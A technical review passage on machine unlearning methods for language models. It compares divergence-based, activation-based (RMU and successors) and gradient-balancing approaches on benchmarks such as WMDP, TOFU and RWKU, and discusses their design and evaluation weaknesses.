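Before training, the model hardly ever answers "No idea", so the KL forget loss starts with nearly its largest possible gradient. The retain gradient starts at zero under either divergence because the model is still identical to the original. Singh and colleagues claim that KL therefore makes large, unopposed changes at the start, and that later training can't repair the damage. With Jensen-Shannon, both gradients start near zero and grow together. In their plots, the quality of general answers falls early under KL and stays down, but remains stable under Jensen-Shannon. However, JensUn's retain loss rises for about the first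 50 steps, and performance on the retain set drops before it recovers.

They also credit the upper bound of $\log 2$ for JensUn's stability. An upper bound is essential in *f-FUM* (2026), an unlearning method for image classifiers that maximises a divergence. JensUn minimises one, and KL, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, cannot fall below zero, so the upper bound matters here mainly through its effect on the gradients.

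The derivation also shows that, at each position, the Jensen-Shannon gradient of the forget loss is the KL gradient multiplied by $\tfrac12 p\log\tfrac{1+p}{p}$. JensUn's forget loss is therefore refusal training with a weight on each token, which starts near zero and rises to 0.35 as the model learns the refusal. This loss depends only on the probability of the prescribed token, so it is a text-based objective, even though its formula is distribution-based. The retain loss does use the whole distribution.

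### Results on little-known facts and celebrities

Singh and colleagues wrote a test called Less Prominent Facts (LPF), whose forget set has 100 questions about five historical topics, among them the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. Another 500 questions cover related events, and 100 of these are held out from training. They ask each forget-set question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three retain-set questions with answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if a separate language model judges every response wrong. In one set of runs, asking each question only once would have missed up to 43 percentage points of remaining knowledge.

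The win rate measures general quality. A judge compares the model's answers to 300 everyday instructions with the original model's, and 0.5 means equally good. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Held-out retain accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |
| KL in both losses | 1% | 51% | 0.36 |
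| RMU | 12% | 59% | 0.37 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 47% | 0.22 |

Here, models forget as thoroughly with KL as with Jensen-Shannon, but they differ in what else they lose. Forgetting also lasted better with JensUn than with KL when the researchers trained the models further.

On RWKU, Singh and colleagues unlearned ten celebrities at once from Phi-3 Mini. JensUn cut worst-case accuracy from 91% to 16% on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 79% to 6% on ordinary ones. GradDiff cut it to 22% on both, and NPO to 55% and 50%. JensUn's win rate was 0.52, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from about 60% to 41% and 42% on the two question types. With twenty celebrities and the same settings, JensUn removed less, leaving worst-case accuracy at 20% and 17%.

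Since JensUn teaches a fixed refusal, they also checked whether refusals spread to questions the model should still answer. Of 4,000 answers to LPF retain questions, 3.4% were refusals and 0.8% were repeated refusal words. The combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for those about the Cod Wars. The check is lenient because it used the 400 retain questions from training, each in its original form and nine paraphrases. It therefore provides little evidence about topics outside the retain set.

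### How much is the divergence and how much the tuning?

The evidence for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence over KL comes from one model and one set of 100 questions. Singh and colleagues did not include KL in the RWKU comparison or in their LPF runs on two other models. On LPF, they changed the divergence in both losses at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

They also tuned the two versions unequally. They tested five retain weights for JensUn but report no such search for KL. For KL they report two learning rates, and they tried nothing in between. The lower one left 66% of the facts in place and the higher one left 1%. JensUn was also sensitive to tuning, with forget accuracy of at most 2% for retain weights from 0.5 to 2 but 38% at a weight of 3. One result does support their explanation: KL's win rate had already fallen to 0.42 at the lower learning rate, when most of the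 facts remained. However, that figure comes from only 100 instructions, so chance could account for much of the drop.

The optimiser complicates the explanation too. Singh and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that the first steps are about equally long whether the gradient is large or small. A small forget gradient therefore doesn't by itself make the first steps small. The balance between the two losses can still matter once the retain gradient is no longer zero. When the refusal token has a probability of 0.001, switching from KL to Jensen-Shannon shrinks the forget gradient about 290-fold but the retain gradient only about fourfold, so the retain loss has about 70 times as much weight relative to the forget loss as it does under KL. This advantage is gone by the time the model has learned the refusal. Jensen-Shannon therefore acts much like a schedule that favours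 the retain loss early in training and allows more forgetting later. A KL run with a gradually increasing forget weight would show whether the divergence adds anything beyond that schedule, but Singh and colleagues report no such run.

Later work by an overlapping team suggests that the choice of divergence is not enough to balance forgetting and retention. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept Jensen-Shannon in a successor called JensUn++, but found that the forget gradient still dominated early in training. They therefore rescale the forget loss at each step so that its gradient matches the size of the retain gradient. Without this rescaling, the model failed to forget at the usual learning rate, and the higher rate needed for forgetting damaged the retained knowledge.

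Their tests also show that better tuning of GradDiff, an older method, removed JensUn's advantage in general answer quality but not its advantages in forgetting and in keeping related knowledge. They used GradDiff to make a model forget the Challenger disaster, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one used on LPF and a more varied retain set. The model forgot every target fact and scored 0.48 on a stricter version of the win rate, compared with about 0.45 for JensUn. JensUn kept more of the related knowledge, with 49% retain accuracy against 41%. When the model had to forget four topics in turn, 14% of the facts remained after JensUn and 38% after GradDiff, but GradDiff had the better win rate, 0.47 against 0.38.

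The training text can matter as much as the divergence. JensUn++ also trains the model to stop partway through the true answer and refuse. When Peleg and colleagues removed these examples but kept the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the share of Challenger facts that the model still revealed rose from 0% to 48%, even though the training loss had fallen below 0.000001.

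## How does unlearning through hidden activations work?

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the best-known activation-based method, computes its forget loss from the model's hidden activations, whereas every forget loss so far depends on output probabilities. RMU pushes all the vectors that an intermediate layer computes for forget-set texts towards the same random vector, which leaves the later layers with little to compute an answer from. It needs only passages about the unwanted subject, without questions, answers or substitute texts.

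### RMU step by step

Li and colleagues, who published RMU together with WMDP, start by choosing a layer $\ell$. They draw a vector with random entries between 0 and 1, rescale it to length 1 and keep this vector $u$ fixed throughout training. A scale $c$ sets the length of the target $cu$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_t - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_t - h_t^{\text{orig}}\|^2\Big].$$

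Here $h_t$ is the activation that the model being trained computes for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's activation for the same token. The first term pulls the activation of every forget-set token towards $cu$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values.

Li and colleagues change only the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, which saves memory on large models. To remove two subjects, they alternate between one update on biosecurity texts and one on cybersecurity texts.

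The entries of RMU's random direction $u$ are all positive, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with near 0 for truly random directions. Different runs of RMU therefore push activations in broadly similar directions.

Researchers choose the layer and scale by search, and published settings vary widely. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues use $\ell = 7$, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for the 32-layer model Zephyr-7B, and train for 500 steps. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues, who devised the G-effect, chose layer 9 with $c = 4$ for Phi-1.5 and layer 21 with $c = 2$ for Llama-2-7B.

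In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 64% to 31% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44% to 28%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58% to 57%. On the larger Yi-34B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 75% to 31% and the MMLU score from 73% to 71%. The MMLU average does not show the damage to subjects close to the target. Scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those on college biology and computer science held up.

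### Why the upper layers lose the answer

The layers above $\ell$ receive the prompt only as the activations at layer $\ell$, one vector per token. If training succeeded perfectly, each of those vectors would equal $cu$ for every forget-set prompt, so the upper layers would produce the same output whichever virus the question was about.

Dang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $g$ stand for all the layers above $\ell$ and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits. In a well-unlearned model, the activation is $cu + \epsilon$ with a small error $\epsilon$, so to first order

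$$z \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $g$ at $cu$. The first term is the same for every forget-set prompt. Dang and colleagues assume that $\epsilon$ is random noise, in which case the logits scatter around a point that has nothing to do with the question, and the model writes wrong or nonsensical text.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because $\epsilon$ contains everything about the prompt that survives at layer $\ell$. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a study of the internals of RMU models, gives reason to doubt it. When the text was hazardous, RMU mostly worked by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). A simple intervention that cleared the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, so $\epsilon$ evidently includes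 some of the original signal.

The length of the target matters as well as its direction. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that longer activations in the early layers are harder for later layers to process. A likely reason is that, in most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard length, computes something from it and adds the result to the unscaled running total. If the total has length 2 and a later layer adds a vector of length 4, the new vector dominates the sum. But if RMU has stretched the total to length 20, the same addition hardly changes its direction, so the junk persists to the output.

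Dang and colleagues argue that RMU lowers the model's confidence. They had Zephyr answer 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at each of the first 30 tokens. After RMU, these logits were lower on average and less spread out. This is only indirect evidence of lower confidence, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### When the scale is too small

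Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr at each layer from 3 to 31, with $c$ fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 upwards. Activations get longer with depth. In the early layers, activations for forget-set texts started out shorter than $c$ and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than $c$, their length didn't change, and the forget loss didn't converge.

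Dang and colleagues report this failure without fully explaining it. One plausible cause is that RMU trains only three layers, which can add to the residual stream but cannot rewrite what earlier layers put there. Suppose the three layers add a vector of length 6.5 along $u$ to an existing vector at right angles to it. The sum has a cosine similarity with $u$ of 0.91 if the existing vector has length 3, but only 0.21 if it has length 30. To bring the sum closer to the direction of $u$, the three layers would have to cancel the existing vector, which is different for every token.

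Raising $c$ helps at a price. At layer 7, a larger $c$ aligned the activations more closely with $u$ and lowered WMDP accuracy further, but also cost more on MMLU. Dang and colleagues therefore propose Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length separately for each text:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\|h^{\text{orig}}\|\,u.$$

The Adaptive RMU results use $\beta = 5$, one of four values tried (2, 3, 5 and 10), so the target is always five times as long as the original activation. At layer 7, accuracy fell to 24% on the biosecurity questions (29% with RMU) and to 55% on MMLU (57% with RMU). Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU reduced accuracy by 15.6% more than RMU on the biosecurity questions and by 9.6% more on the cybersecurity questions.

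Those averages make the improvement look larger than it would be in practice. The comparison used the same $c$ for RMU at every layer, whereas a developer who wanted to use layer 20 would search for a suitable $c$ there. Adaptive RMU's advantage is that it shortens this search, though $\beta$ and the layer still need tuning, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge.

Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity with a different measure. They calculated the G-effect of RMU's forget loss on Llama-2-7B with $\ell$ set to the 11th layer, the 22nd and the last one before the logits. The 22nd layer worked best. The results also varied with $c$, and a poor value could even work against unlearning. At every layer they tried, the removal did similar damage to the rest of the model, as it does with gradient ascent. Even after tuning and with a retain term, RMU reduced extraction strength on the retained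 TOFU authors from 0.83 to 0.13, while reducing it on the ten forgotten authors from 0.77 to 0.

Intervening at early layers worked best for Zephyr on WMDP, but a middle layer worked best for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, with a $c$ of just 2. The models, forget sets and measures all differ, so neither result gives a rule for choosing $\ell$ on a new model.

### Other places to send an activation

RMU's target activation is arbitrary, and other methods use different targets. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant called RSV, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector of length $c$. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features of an activation alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. It proposes disturbing only selected features. The choice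 of target can also have side effects. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction associated with truth, the model became more truthful.

**Representation rerouting (RR)** has no target vector. It penalises similarity to the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RR}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\max\big(0,\; \cos(h_t, h_t^{\text{orig}})\big)\big].$$

The RR loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, and training on it then stops changing the activation. RR uses neither $u$ nor $c$. It also doesn't determine which direction the new activation ends up in, because in a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to any given vector. Like gradient ascent, RR specifies only what to move away from, but its loss can't fall below zero.

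That floor doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. If an activation with two entries, $(a, b)$, is replaced with $(-b, a)$, the new vector is always at right angles to the old one, so the loss is zero for every prompt, yet $a$ and $b$ can still be read off the result. The same rotation works on 4,096 entries taken in pairs. The upper layers would fail only because they were trained on the old arrangement. RMU's target is stricter, since a model that matched it exactly would have the same activation for every forget-set prompt and would retain nothing about the question at that layer.

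**MLP Breaking** applies the right-angle condition to the output of a layer's feed-forward network (MLP), making it orthogonal to the original output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. This changes the MLP's contribution but leaves those of attention and lower layers in place. Some variants change only minor components of the activations, which are directions in which most texts produce little activation.

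**LUNAR** moves forget-set activations into the region where the model's activations lie when it declines to answer. The upper layers can process these activations, so the output is a fluent refusal. A simple way to find the direction in which to move them is to average the activations over prompts that the model already declines and subtract the average over the forget-set prompts. According to *TULIP*, LUNAR works at the single layer that best elicits refusals.

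When the target is an exact vector, training is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose only one matrix $M$ changes, the last one in a layer's MLP. Let the columns of $K_f$ be the inputs that $M$ receives on forget-set tokens, $V$ the outputs it should give for them, and $K_r$ its inputs on retain-set tokens. The best change $\Delta$ minimises

$$\|(M+\Delta)K_f - V\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta K_r\|^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives a closed-form solution (as long as the matrix in the last bracket is invertible):

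$$\Delta = (V - M K_f)\,K_f^{\top}\big(K_f K_f^{\top} + \lambda K_r K_r^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

The formula gives an exact solution because the inputs to $M$ come from weights that stay fixed. An output-level loss has no such formula, since the layers above $M$ are nonlinear.

The formula also shows that removal requires larger changes when forget-set and retain-set inputs are more similar. If two such inputs are at right angles, $M$ can change its response to one without affecting its response to the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, the change that leaves the retained response untouched has to be about seven times as large. Large changes are more likely to affect texts in neither set.

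### Finding the layer instead of searching for it

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) chooses layers by looking for where the model stores the knowledge. It uses causal tracing, which runs the model on each prompt in three ways. A normal run records the activations and the probability of the correct answer's first token. A second run adds noise to the input so that the model fails. Further runs keep the noise but restore one recorded activation at a time. If restoring the MLP output at some layer brings back the correct answer, that MLP contributes strongly to it. KUDA then slides a window over the layers to select the group whose MLPs contribute most.

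Within this group, KUDA changes only the last matrix of each MLP. Like RR, it uses a forget loss that pushes the activation at the group's top layer away from its original position without setting a target position. A second loss keeps the activation from moving too far.

Fang and colleagues also replace the usual weight between the forget and retain losses with a geometric restriction. If an update $\Delta$ to a weight matrix satisfies $x\Delta = 0$ for every retain-set input $x$, the matrix's outputs on those inputs don't change. These updates form the null space of the retain inputs. Inputs from varied retain texts span almost every direction, so hardly any updates satisfy the condition exactly. KUDA therefore relaxes it and projects each gradient into directions in which the retain inputs have only small components. Fang and colleagues report nearly complete removal with a utility loss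 of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

Causal tracing shows where restoring an activation helps the model answer. Editing the layer with the largest effect doesn't necessarily do the least damage, and the method still uses one group of layers for the entire forget set.

*TULIP* disputes that last choice. In its transplant experiment, a model that had never seen the forget set produced the forgotten tokens from a single borrowed activation. The experiment also located the layer at which each answer was complete, defined as the earliest layer from which the transplant works at that layer and at every later one. On ten TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B, this layer varied widely between tokens. An intervention at a fixed layer would therefore come too early for some tokens, leaving later layers to finish forming the answer, and too late for others.

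A developer has no model that never saw the data, so TULIP, the method, estimates the boundary with the "logit lens". This technique applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and shows which token the model would predict at that point. The estimated boundary $\hat\ell$ is the earliest layer from which the true token $y$ stays on top. If $w_y$ is the row of the output matrix that produces the logit for $y$, and $\phi$ is the final normalisation, the forget loss is

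$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TULIP}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\cos^2\big(\phi(h^{(\hat\ell)}),\, w_y\big)\Big].$$

The loss is lowest when the two vectors are at right angles, which sets the logit for $y$ to zero under the lens. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to the boundary. Since a layer that is early for one token can be a read-out layer for another, the retain loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

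Unlike RMU's target, TULIP's target depends on the token that the text contains. TULIP is therefore close to a text-based objective applied at an intermediate layer, and like text-based objectives, it acts on ordinary words as well as facts, which is a weakness.

The table gives forget quality on TOFU, with the scores for 2, 10 and 20 forgotten authors in that order.

| Model | RMU | LUNAR | TULIP |
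|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.89, 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10, 0.39, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.20, 0.37 | 0.77, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.09, 0.36, 0.03 | 0.44, 0.00, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.49, 0.51 |

TULIP scores highest in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is 20 authors on the 3-billion-parameter model, where LUNAR leads with 0.37 but has lower utility (0.76 against TULIP's 0.88). On the 8-billion-parameter model, TULIP's utility is at least as high as that of RMU and LUNAR. Scores for these older methods vary a lot between runs. For example, LUNAR's 0.54 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.41. On PISTOL, a test built from invented contracts between companies, TULIP scored at least 0.75 on all three models, while neither RMU nor LUNAR exceeded 0.28.

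These comparisons change both the layer and the target. The paper also reports that adding the same selection rule to existing methods improved them, which is better evidence for choosing layers per token.

### Different losses for knowledge and for toxicity

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that the right activation loss depends on what the model should unlearn. Earlier research located factual recall at particular token positions and layers, and traced toxic language to directions that preference training bypasses but does not remove. The paper therefore uses one loss for dangerous knowledge and another for toxicity.

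For dangerous knowledge, Atil and colleagues keep RMU's random direction but replace both squared distances with cosine distances:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_t \big(1 - \cos(h_t,\, c\,u)\big)\Big].$$

A cosine loss is meant to control an activation's direction without penalising harmless changes in its length. The target's scale, $c$, drops out because the cosine doesn't depend on the length of either vector. This avoids the problem of setting $c$ too small, but the loss no longer encourages the longer activations that Li and colleagues considered important.

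During training, a reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE adjusts the weight $\alpha$ on the retain loss towards values that lower the total loss. As described, the rule is biased towards smaller values of $\alpha$, because the retain loss is never negative, so reducing $\alpha$ always lowers the total, even if the model is losing its general abilities.

The same kind of loss barely worked on toxicity, with a reduction of only 2–3%. For this goal, Atil and colleagues first train a linear classifier, or probe, at each of several layers to distinguish toxic from harmless text. The probe's weights give a toxicity direction $d^{(i)}$ for layer $i$. The forget loss then pushes the activation of a toxic text's last token to be orthogonal to that direction at every chosen layer:

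$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_{i} \big(h_{\text{last}}^{(i)} \cdot d^{(i)}\big)^2\Big].$$

The activation-based loss uses nine layers, three each from the lower, middle and upper parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions of different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so no single direction would work for the whole model. Using layers at several depths should also keep later layers from restoring what was removed at an earlier one. Training with this loss reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

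Methods are compared by multiplying a forgetting score by the MMLU score, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. An MMLU accuracy of 65% becomes 0.53 after this correction, so a model with that accuracy would score 0.53 overall if it forgot everything it was meant to forget and lost no accuracy. The original model already scores around 0.3 before unlearning, because it gets some of the dangerous questions wrong and doesn't always write toxic text.

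| Goal | Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| | Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
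| | Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The new loss for dangerous knowledge scored highest on three models but zero on Llama-3.1-8B, which means that model did no better than guessing on MMLU. The bias in the rule for $\alpha$ could have caused this collapse, but the results don't confirm that it did. Adaptive RMU also reduced Mistral-7B to guessing, so scaling the target to the activation doesn't make a method safe to reuse without tuning. RMU itself had almost no effect on three of the four models, in sharp contrast to its results on Zephyr.

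The toxicity loss ranked first on all four models, although the gain on three of them was only 0.02 or 0.03. On Mistral, the drop in toxicity was one of the largest, but the combined score barely rose, which suggests a substantial loss of general ability. The final retain weights differed widely, from 78 for Mistral to 0.41 for Olmo, so no single fixed value would have suited every model.

The results support the claim that RMU's random direction is a poor fit for toxicity. They are weaker evidence for the specific replacement, since the new loss changes the direction, the number of layers and the token position together. The test also somewhat favours the new loss, because its probes were trained on TRuST, the same annotated dataset that underlies the classifier used to score the outputs, while RMU did not use those labels.

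## How is the rest of the model's knowledge protected?

Every forget loss described so far also damages knowledge other than its target, so nearly every method adds a retain loss. Like forget losses, retain losses can be text-based, distribution-based or activation-based, and a method's two losses don't have to be of the same type. For example, NPO is text-based, but Wang and colleagues use it with a distribution-based retain loss by default.

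### Keeping the text, the distribution or the activation

The text-based version is ordinary next-token training (cross-entropy) on the retain set, as in GradDiff:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Training on the retain text keeps its answers likely but does not protect the model's other predictions. For example, if the original model gave "novelist" a probability of 0.6 and "writer" 0.3, and the retain text contains "novelist", the loss is lowest when the probability of "novelist" rises to 1, which reduces that of "writer" to zero.

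A distribution-based retain loss compares the whole output distribution with that of the original model, $p_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) uses this direction, forward KL, to make the unlearned model cover everything the original might predict. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls it the standard choice. Its weakness is that it only lightly penalises new predictions, such as the opening word of a refusal when refusals have started to spread to retained questions.

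The activation-based version is the second half of RMU's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\|h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{orig}}\|^2\Big].$$

A retain loss that compares activations protects only the layers up to the one where it makes the comparison. That is enough for RMU, which does not update the higher layers. If an output-level forget loss trains the whole network, however, the upper layers can change without affecting the retain loss. The retain loss also penalises changes equally in every direction, although the upper layers may depend on some directions much more than others.

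### Why the first step goes unopposed

Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the original. The gradients show what follows from that. With $e_y$ for the vector that is 1 at the true token and 0 elsewhere, they are, at a single position and leaving out constant factors:

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = p_\theta - e_y, \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = p_\theta - p_0, \qquad \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}} = 2\,(h - h^{\mathrm{orig}}).$$

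The gradients of the KL and activation retain losses are both zero at the start, so the forget loss alone determines the first update. Raising the retain weight $\lambda$ does not change that update.

After the weights have moved by a small amount $\delta$, the KL loss is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the retain-set predictions react to changes in the weights. Its gradient is $F\delta$, so the loss exerts no pull at the original weights and a stronger pull back towards them as the model drifts. Training settles where this pull balances the forget gradient, so some drift remains unless the forget gradient has fallen to zero.

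Cross-entropy does have a gradient at the start, unless the model already predicts the retain texts perfectly. A model fine-tuned on TOFU predicts them almost perfectly, so the early protection is also weak there. Singh and colleagues use the same zero gradient to argue for Jensen-Shannon divergence, which shrinks the forget gradient during these first steps.

### Which retain loss helps most?

Wang and colleagues compared the three retain losses with NPO as the forget loss, using the G-effect, their gradient-based estimate of how each unlearning step changes performance. Cross-entropy and KL both helped preserve performance on the retained data, and KL had the stronger effect. The activation term was too unstable to be useful. They recommend KL as the default.

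The result for KL is a little surprising, since the G-effect measures prediction loss on retained data, which cross-entropy trains directly. But Wang and colleagues gave all three terms the same weight, so KL may have done best only because its gradient was larger. Equal weights are an even bigger problem for the activation term. Dang and colleagues used a retain weight of 1200 for RMU, which can't be carried over to NPO but suggests that 1 was a poor choice. Wang and colleagues also used the reverse KL divergence, which penalises new predictions much more than the usual forward KL.

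The comparison covers one forget loss, one model (Llama-2-7B) and one task (ten TOFU authors), over about 60 steps. It is a reasonable argument for trying KL first with NPO, but provides little evidence about the retain loss that RMU needs.

### Questions next to the forgotten subject

All three losses protect the model only on texts like those in the retain set. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the model near the edge of the forgotten subject by putting a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the second. The retain set was general Wikipedia text.

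RMU barely lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on plain MMLU, from 58% to 57%. When a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, accuracy fell from 56% to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the same question.

RA² changes the forget loss so that it pulls each forget-set activation towards the three most similar of 5,000 reference activations taken from retain texts. It also applies an activation-based retain loss one layer higher. The table shows the results when Ling and colleagues varied the retain weight, and when they reversed the forget loss to push activations away from the references.

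| Forget loss | Retain weight | Biosecurity questions | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards retain activations | 0 | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| Towards retain activations | 80 | 27% | 55% | 29% |
| Towards retain activations | 260 | 29% | 57% | 43% |
| Away from retain activations | 260 | 30% | 57% | 24% |

Setting the retain loss's weight to 80 restores almost all of the MMLU score, but almost none of the score on subjects close to the forgotten one. Someone who tuned the weight on MMLU alone could easily stop at 80 and miss this damage. In the last row, the retain loss is unchanged but its benefit disappears, because it can't make up for a forget loss that produces activations the later layers can't use.

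### Finding a direction that lowers both losses

The usual way to combine the two losses is to add them with a fixed weight. Qiu and colleagues consider this too heuristic to balance forgetting and retention well. Two small vectors show the difficulty. Let $a$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $b$ the gradient of the retain loss:

$$a = (-6,\, 8), \qquad b = (1,\, 0).$$

A small step along $-d$ changes the forget loss in proportion to $-a\cdot d$ and the retain loss in proportion to $-b\cdot d$, so both losses fall if $a\cdot d$ and $b\cdot d$ are positive. With the plain sum $d = a + b = (-5, 8)$, the retain loss rises because $b\cdot d = -5$.

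With $d = a + \lambda b$, both losses fall for any $\lambda$ between 6 and 16.7. If the forget gradient doubles in length later in training, the range becomes 12 to 33.3, so $\lambda = 10$ is then too small and the retain loss rises.

NGDiff, from Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, scales both gradients to length 1 before adding them:

$$d = \frac{a}{\|a\|} + \frac{b}{\|b\|} = (0.4,\, 0.8).$$

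If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the dot product of $d$ with either unit gradient is $1 + \cos\theta$, which is never negative. NGDiff is equivalent to resetting $\lambda$ to $\|a\|/\|b\|$ at every step, and that value is always within the safe range.

MOLLM, from Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, removes from each gradient the part that lies along the others. For two gradients,

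$$a^* = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b = (0,\, 8), \qquad b^* = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a = (0.64,\, 0.48).$$

The average of $a^*$ and $b^*$ is $(0.32, 4.24)$. To first order, a step against $a^*$ lowers the forget loss without changing the retain loss, and a step against $b^*$ lowers the retain loss without changing the forget loss, so a step against the average lowers both.

PCGrad, an older method for training on several tasks, can give retention priority by projecting only the forget gradient. It then uses $a^* + b = (1, 8)$. These are the changes for a step of the same small length in each direction:

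| Rule | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −10.0 | +0.53 |
| NGDiff | −4.5 | −0.45 |
| MOLLM | −7.5 | −0.08 |
| PCGrad, retention first | −7.2 | −0.12 |

All of this depends on the gradients not being directly opposed. At $\cos\theta = -0.99$, about as entangled as the networks in the grokking study before their late jump in generalisation, $1 + \cos\theta$ is only 0.01 and NGDiff makes hardly any progress on either loss. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that along any single direction in which the two gradients conflict strongly enough, an update that improves one loss must worsen the other.

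A KL retain loss creates a further problem at the start of unlearning. It is already at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and any change to the predictions on the retain set raises it. MOLLM includes such a loss and shortens each update to the length of the smallest gradient. As described, its first update would have length zero, although rounding errors or random dropout could make the gradient nonzero. NGDiff avoids this problem because its retain loss is cross-entropy.

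### What the new rules achieved

Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff by unlearning twenty TOFU authors from five models. With equal fixed weights, the score for verbatim memory of the forget set fell from 1 to 0.001 on Falcon-1B but only to 0.945 on Mistral-7B. NGDiff brought it below 0.05 on all five models. With NGDiff, the score on retained questions, which also started at about 1, stayed above 0.7 on four models but fell to 0.43 on Falcon-1B, where a simpler rule that normalises the loss values kept it at 0.52.

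NGDiff also sets its learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it fits a parabola to the retain loss along the update direction and uses the step length at the parabola's minimum. On Phi-1.5, this raised the retained score from 0.61 to 0.75. Equal weights without the automatic learning rate scored 0.31, so normalisation accounts for much of the gain over equal weights. Normalisation keeps the forget gradient at the same length however small the original gradient becomes, so combining NGDiff with NPO would largely cancel the way NPO slows its updates as forgetting progresses.

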